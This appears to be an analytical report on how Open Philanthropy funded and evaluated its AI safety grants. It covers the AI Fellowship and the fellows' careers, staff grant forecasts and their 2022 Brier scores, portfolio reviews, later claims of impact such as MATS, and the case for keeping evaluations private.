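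At Berkeley, Levine and Dragan worked with their student Siddharth Reddy on how a machine can infer what a person wants when the person misunderstands how the machine works. This work fits the project's subject, although the grant may not have paid for it. Dragan went on to lead AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, and Levine co-founded Physical Intelligence, a company that builds general-purpose AI for robots.

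Open Philanthropy was satisfied enough to keep funding the labs. It planned to judge Liang's grant partly by how well the lab had brought students into the field, and later recommended another $1.5 million over three years. *UC Berkeley* (2025) records a $775,000 gift to Dragan's lab. These renewals are a favorable sign, though they come from the funder that originally chose the labs.

Berkeley became a center of Open Philanthropy's academic work. Before the Levine and Dragan grant, it had recommended $5,555,550 to launch Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI, as it explained in *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)*. Good Ventures reported two later grants, $1,145,000 for Pieter Abbeel and Aviv Tamar (*UC Berkeley*, 2018) and $1,111,000 for Steinhardt (*UC Berkeley*, 2019). Steinhardt had helped review MIRI's papers in 2016, and by 2019 he was running a research group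 and could take on students.

### The AI fellowship

The fellowship was still in preparation in June 2017, and applications had closed by 4 December, according to GiveWell's transcript. In May 2018 Open Philanthropy chose the first seven fellows from more than 180 applicants. It first estimated the cost at $1,135,000 over five years, according to Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2018). Open Philanthropy had warned that tuition and exchange rates made the total uncertain, and it later raised the estimate to $1,245,000.

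Each fellow received a $40,000 stipend and $10,000 for research costs every year through the fifth year of the doctorate, and Open Philanthropy also paid tuition and fees, according to GradFund, an advisory service for graduate students at Rutgers University. Open Philanthropy planned to bring the fellows together once or twice a year to help them form a community.

Open Philanthropy selected fellows partly for their interest in the long-term effects of AI, but gave them a "broad mandate" to decide which research was most valuable, so they did not have to work on AI safety. Three of the seven fellows in the first class worked on problems close to safety: Raghunathan on making machine learning provably reliable, Felix Berkenkamp on robots that learn without taking dangerous actions, and Ruth Fong on understanding what happens inside neural networks. The other four did more general AI research.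 One of them, Noam Brown, had built Libratus, the first AI to beat top humans at no-limit poker.

| Class | Awarded | Fellows | Applicants | Estimated support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | May 2018 | 7 | more than 180 | $1,245,000 |
| 2019 | May 2019 | 8 | more than 175 | $2,325,000 |
| 2020 | May 2020 | 10 | more than 380 | $2,300,000 |
| 2021 | April 2021 | 4 or 5 | 397 | $1,000,000 or $1,300,000 |
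| 2022 | April 2022 | 11 | not stated | $1,840,000 |

The figures for 2021 conflict. Open Philanthropy announced four fellows and $1 million but then described five people, while Good Ventures recorded five fellows and $1.3 million. The extra $300,000 is about the cost of one more fellow, so Open Philanthropy probably added someone without updating its total. If so, the five classes had 41 fellows and cost about $9 million, much less than the funder gave MIRI.

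Karnofsky hoped that the senior and junior grants would reinforce each other, and there are signs that they did. At least seven of the 41 fellows had an adviser whose research Open Philanthropy already funded. Liang advised Raghunathan and later Qian Huang, Dragan advised two others, and Steinhardt advised three. Open Philanthropy noted that Chris Maddison, a fellow in the first class, was within two years supervising one of the 2020 fellows at the University of Toronto. These professors would have attracted strong students anyway, so the overlap doesn't prove that the grants drew anyone into the field.

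The fellows' interests also moved toward safety. None of the seven biographies in the 2018 announcement mentions aligning AI with human values or intentions. In 2022, seven of the eleven that Open Philanthropy published use some form of the word "align". Part of the change came from the Future of Life Institute, which paid half the cost of five fellows that year and whose own program is specifically for research on existential safety. But three of the six fellows whom Open Philanthropy funded alone also used the word. Students were probably more willing by then to describe their work as alignment research, which is roughly what one would expect if field building had succeeded.

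The program seems to have ended with that class. Asya Bergal of Open Philanthropy invited applications in October 2021, and the funder's list of classes, *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, stops at 2022. The reason is unclear, but Open Philanthropy may have decided that the Future of Life Institute was now meeting the same need, since the two had just shared so many fellows. The institute has since paused its own fellowships while it rethinks them, and is taking no applications in autumn 2026.

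### The fellows' careers

The first class has done well, mostly outside research on catastrophic risk. Raghunathan, who became a professor at Carnegie Mellon and continued to work on reliable machine learning, has the clearest safety career of the seven. Fong went on to teach computer science at Princeton, and Berkenkamp joined Bosch's AI research center. Maddison became a professor working on general machine learning methods. Jon Gauthier moved into the neuroscience of speech, and Michael Janner's doctoral research used generative models to plan actions.

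Brown has probably had the largest effect on AI, though mainly by making it more capable. After working on game-playing systems at Meta, he joined OpenAI in 2023 and helped develop its reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

Later classes included people who became prominent in AI safety. Dan Hendrycks, a 2020 fellow, founded the Center for AI Safety, and Ethan Perez, from the same class, went to Anthropic to do safety research. Adam Gleave, chosen in 2022, co-founded the safety research group FAR AI. Aidan Gomez, a 2019 fellow, instead co-founded Cohere, which builds large language models. Open Philanthropy had written in *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2019) that Gomez was looking for ways to scale neural networks "towards trillions of parameters".

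The fellowship selected people who were already likely to succeed, which makes it harder for a funder that expects most of its bets to fail to count Hendrycks and Perez as the successes that justify the rest. In 2018 it took fewer than 4% of applicants. Those accepted included Brown, who had already beaten the poker professionals, and Maddison, who had been a founding member of DeepMind's AlphaGo project. Hendrycks was already working on safe AI when he applied. Gleave was in the fifth year of his doctorate, so the fellowship came too late to shape much of it.

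Many fellows could also have managed without the money. Bergal (2021), in *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, welcomed students who had other funding, and Fong thanked the Rhodes Trust alongside Open Philanthropy in the University of Oxford's *DPhil student Ruth Fong selected as AI Fellow*. The program could help such students mainly through its community and the freedom to change subject. A list of jobs doesn't show either effect. It would be more informative to know how many fellows changed their research because of the program, and how fellows' careers compare with those of applicants who narrowly missed out.

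## How Open Philanthropy judged its AI grants

Comparing fellows with rejected applicants would test only one program, but Open Philanthropy could use forecasts to judge any grant. Before approving a grant, staff wrote down what they expected to happen and how likely it was, so that they could check their predictions later. According to Open Philanthropy's *Internal Forecasts*, they began experimenting with forecasts in early 2016 to state the predictions that were already implicit in their decisions.

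### Forecasts with probabilities and dates

At the June 2017 event, Karnofsky said that anyone proposing a grant filled in an internal document explaining what they hoped for, what success would look like and how Open Philanthropy would decide whether to renew (GiveWell's transcript). They also had to include measurable predictions with probabilities, even if these were only vaguely related to the grant. In December he told a New York audience that the predictions had due dates, and that staff could check them when a grant came up for renewal (transcript in GiveWell, 2018).

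His example was a grant to expand animal welfare campaigns in India. The proposer might estimate an 80% chance that at least one company would make a major pledge within two years. That single outcome can't show whether 80% was the right number, so the funder has to pool many predictions. If staff make ten separate predictions at 80%, about eight should come true. If only five do, the staff are probably overconfident. Ten is still a small sample, because even a forecaster whose 80% predictions come true 80% of the time in the long run will see six or fewer out of ten come true about one time in eight.

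This property, called calibration, measures the quality of a funder's forecasts rather than its grants. A funder could be perfectly calibrated while correctly predicting that its grants would achieve little. But calibration matters a great deal for hits-based giving, which depends on knowing whether a long shot has a 10% chance or a 1% chance. Those low probabilities are the hardest to check. A funder that makes twenty bets with a 10% chance each still has a 12% chance of seeing no successes.

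### What to count in AI safety

When an audience member asked in June what predictions Open Philanthropy made about global catastrophic risks, Karnofsky said such predictions were especially hard to make. The AI grants ultimately aimed to reduce "some very small, very far off risks". If no catastrophe happens, that could be because the grants worked or because there was never much danger.

Karnofsky therefore proposed an intermediate goal of having more good people working on safety. Staff could count the people in the field, count them again two years later, and ask the funder's technical advisers how good those people and their research were. Staff could also forecast how many good papers would come out. Karnofsky acknowledged that much of this was subjective.

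These measures are sensible, and the headcount is fairly easy to check. But the field could grow for reasons unrelated to the grants, and the advisers were not neutral. Two of them worked at OpenAI, and Karnofsky's example of the research he wanted was the advisers' own backflip paper, so they would have been judging a field that included their own work. Qualified judges without ties like these would have been hard to find in such a small field.

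Karnofsky told the New York audience that he believed Open Philanthropy made "a huge difference in the size of the field" of people paying attention to catastrophic risks. He gave no figures, and his annual reviews of 2017 and 2018 don't include a count of safety researchers either. The omission is strange because he had suggested a headcount himself and could have reported it in one sentence.

### The portfolio reviews

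According to GiveWell's transcript of the San Francisco event, Karnofsky said in December 2017 that staff had just started portfolio reviews. In these reviews, staff looked back at a set of grants, compared events with their predictions, and asked how much impact the grants had had and whether Open Philanthropy was getting good value for its money. In March 2018 Karnofsky reported that the reviews for AI and farm animal welfare were complete. He called this slightly more progress than expected and said Open Philanthropy might publish summaries.

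AI was an odd area to review first, because Karnofsky had said in New York that "90% of the time" two years is too short to know whether philanthropy is having an impact. When he announced that the AI review was complete, the OpenAI grant was a year old and the grants to MIRI and Berkeley were about five months old. The review can't have had much impact to report, which fits his statement that the "hints of impact" came mainly from criminal justice and farm animals. It also covered lessons learned and future expectations, which would be more interesting today. I would especially like to know what staff expected from the OpenAI partnership before OpenAI created its for-profit arm.

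Karnofsky planned to put significant effort into reviews of every major focus area in 2018. In *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, published in April 2019, he named only two reviews, by the criminal justice and farm animal teams, and said the funder had not published summaries of them but still might. He did not mention the AI review that he had called complete a year earlier. That review's age does not fully explain the omission, since he named farm animal welfare both times. Perhaps the other two teams had written new or fuller reviews during 2018 and the AI staff had not.

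Karnofsky also announced a new impact evaluation function under Morgan Davis, the former interim director of operations. It would provide "some degree of independent assessment" of the portfolio reviews and of Open Philanthropy's overall impact. This was a good idea, because the people who choose grants are badly placed to be the only judges of them. But Davis would still be their colleague, and Karnofsky hoped only to understand the impact of one or two portfolios much better in 2020. He did not say that AI would be among them.

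In the same post, Open Philanthropy also planned to investigate the debatable beliefs behind its choice of causes, such as the belief that transformative AI had a nontrivial chance of arriving by 2036. This plan may have been more useful for AI, because the AI grants depended heavily on that belief and staff could examine it without waiting for the grants to produce results.

### The forecast scores of 2022

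In June 2022 Open Philanthropy published scores for its grant forecasts. Staff had made 2,850 predictions by that March (Prieto 2022, *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*). Of the 1,345 ready for scoring, staff had marked 743 as true or false, and about half of those had come true.

The staff were reasonably well calibrated overall. The main exception was the eight predictions they made with more than 90% confidence. Only slightly more than half of these came true, which is a very poor rate, though eight is a small sample.

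Prieto also calculated a Brier score, which measures how far forecasts were from what happened. The score is the average squared difference between the probability given to each event and its outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. For example, an 80% forecast that a company will make a pledge scores 0.04 if it does and 0.64 if it doesn't. Perfect foresight gives 0, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

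Open Philanthropy's average was 0.217, only somewhat better than always answering 50%. The staff knew roughly how confident to be in general, but they were not very good at telling which events would happen, a skill forecasters call resolution. By Prieto's figures, resolution improved the score by 0.037 out of a possible 0.25, and imperfect calibration worsened it by only about 0.004. He suggested that better resolution would take much more time per forecast, since staff made most forecasts in seconds or minutes. Untrained volunteers in the first year of the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, scored about 0.21 on different questions.

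This is a mediocre result for an organization whose job is to choose grants that will succeed. However, many of the predictions were about things like whether a grantee would hire analysts on time, and someone can be bad at predicting hiring dates and still be good at spotting promising organizations. About half of the predictions looked no more than two years ahead, a period Karnofsky had considered too short for judging impact, so the scores mostly reflect predictions about early milestones.

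Prieto also acknowledged that the person who made a prediction usually scored it too, and could be generous to themselves in ambiguous cases. One of his example predictions is a 75% chance that an expert the funder trusts will think a grantee's work is "very good" after two years. This is much like the adviser opinion that Karnofsky had proposed for AI, and it leaves plenty of room for interpretation. Another 487 predictions were overdue and unscored, often because staff were waiting to see whether a grant would be renewed.

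Prieto gave no separate score for AI, although staff had internal charts showing calibration by focus area. Three quarters of the focus areas scored better than 0.25, the score someone would get by always answering 50%. AI could have been among them or among the rest. Staff made about one prediction per $1 million granted, which would imply around 40 predictions for the 2017 AI grants. That would be enough for a rough average score but too few to check calibration at each level of confidence.

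### Spending and claimed results since 2024

The funder has become more confident about its results. Alexander Berger, now its chief executive, wrote in March 2025 that the early grants were old enough to show "material signs" of impact (Berger, 2025, in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*). A year later, in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), he admitted that he had struggled for years to describe the track record crisply. Among the funder's biggest wins, he claimed more than 100,000 lives saved through its global health work and better lives for more than 3 billion farm animals. For AI, he wrote that the funder had "jumpstarted the field" and supported people who went on to do important work, but he gave no measure of the result.

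Berger's main example from AI is MATS, a program that trains people for careers in AI safety. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to the student side project that became MATS, less than 1% of what it had given OpenAI. MATS started with a cohort of five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. It now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100 people, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Berger disclosed that his wife joined the MATS staff in December 2025.

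MATS looks like a hit, and its results are the kind of evidence Karnofsky proposed in 2017, since they concern the number of people in the field. The 80% figure exaggerates the program's effect, though, because MATS accepts only 4–7% of applicants, and many of those it accepts would presumably have found safety jobs anyway. Berger also picked the example in hindsight. One success can justify a hits-based portfolio, but checking whether it does requires comparing the successes with the cost of the other grants. Berger doesn't discuss the OpenAI or MIRI grants in the letter.

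He does admit to a "slow start" in technical safety, which he had discussed the year before. In 2025 the funder made over 200 grants in that area, worth $157 million, more than three times the previous year's $46 million and almost four times the whole AI total for 2017. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the funder committed $168 million across technical safety, security and field building in 2024. It also announced Project Tailwind, which aims to encourage more ambitious new projects in AI safety. Berger warned in his letter that AI giving might not grow dramatically in 2026, because staff might spend their time helping to create organizations that could absorb more money later.

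Berger's explanation for the growth supports Karnofsky's expectation in 2017 that safety research would become more tractable as powerful AI came closer. Berger wrote that by early 2025 better AI had made experimental safety work more tractable, and that the field, which had previously lacked useful lines of research, was now mainly short of money and talent. If he is right, it was reasonable for Open Philanthropy to spend fairly little on technical research in 2017 and concentrate on building the field. But Open Philanthropy also concedes that it was slow to respond when the situation changed.

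### The case for keeping evaluations private

Karnofsky defended private evaluation when somebody asked about failed grants at the San Francisco event in December 2017. He described an attempt to match Haitian farm workers with US visas, which had recruited fewer people than Open Philanthropy hoped. He said Open Philanthropy would sometimes write publicly about such failures but would often discuss them openly only among staff, because publishing too much could harm its programs and its relations with partners and grantees.

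A funder has good reasons to keep some of its judgments about grantees private. A program officer who knows that a grantee will read the review may leave out the most useful criticism. A small charity could lose other donors if its largest funder published doubts about it. Karnofsky also pointed out that opponents could exploit a funder's published thinking during a legislative fight, although this applies much more to criminal justice than to university research on machine learning.

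Open Philanthropy published a harsh assessment of MIRI in 2016 and later gave it much larger grants. Evidently it could criticize a grantee publicly without ending the relationship, at least when the grantee had agreed to the process. OpenAI was harder to criticize publicly because Karnofsky sat on its board and owed it confidentiality.

The secrecy hurts outsiders in several ways. Karnofsky told the San Francisco audience that small donors probably shouldn't copy Open Philanthropy's giving unless they had a lot of trust in its people and approach, since it didn't publish the thorough case that GiveWell did. Outsiders also can't add up all the grants. The *AI safety funder bulletin* used the funder's public grants and could not determine how much it had given to AI safety in non-public ones. Karnofsky had said in June that nobody could calculate the return on hits-based giving because the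 failures were too hard to find. Every funder that keeps its failures private makes them harder to find, which hurts other funders too.

Open Philanthropy could have published much of the useful information without revealing its opinion of any grantee, such as a separate score for its AI forecasts, or its count of safety researchers in 2017 and in later years. Confidentiality is a good reason to keep a frank review of OpenAI private, but it doesn't explain why these figures are missing.
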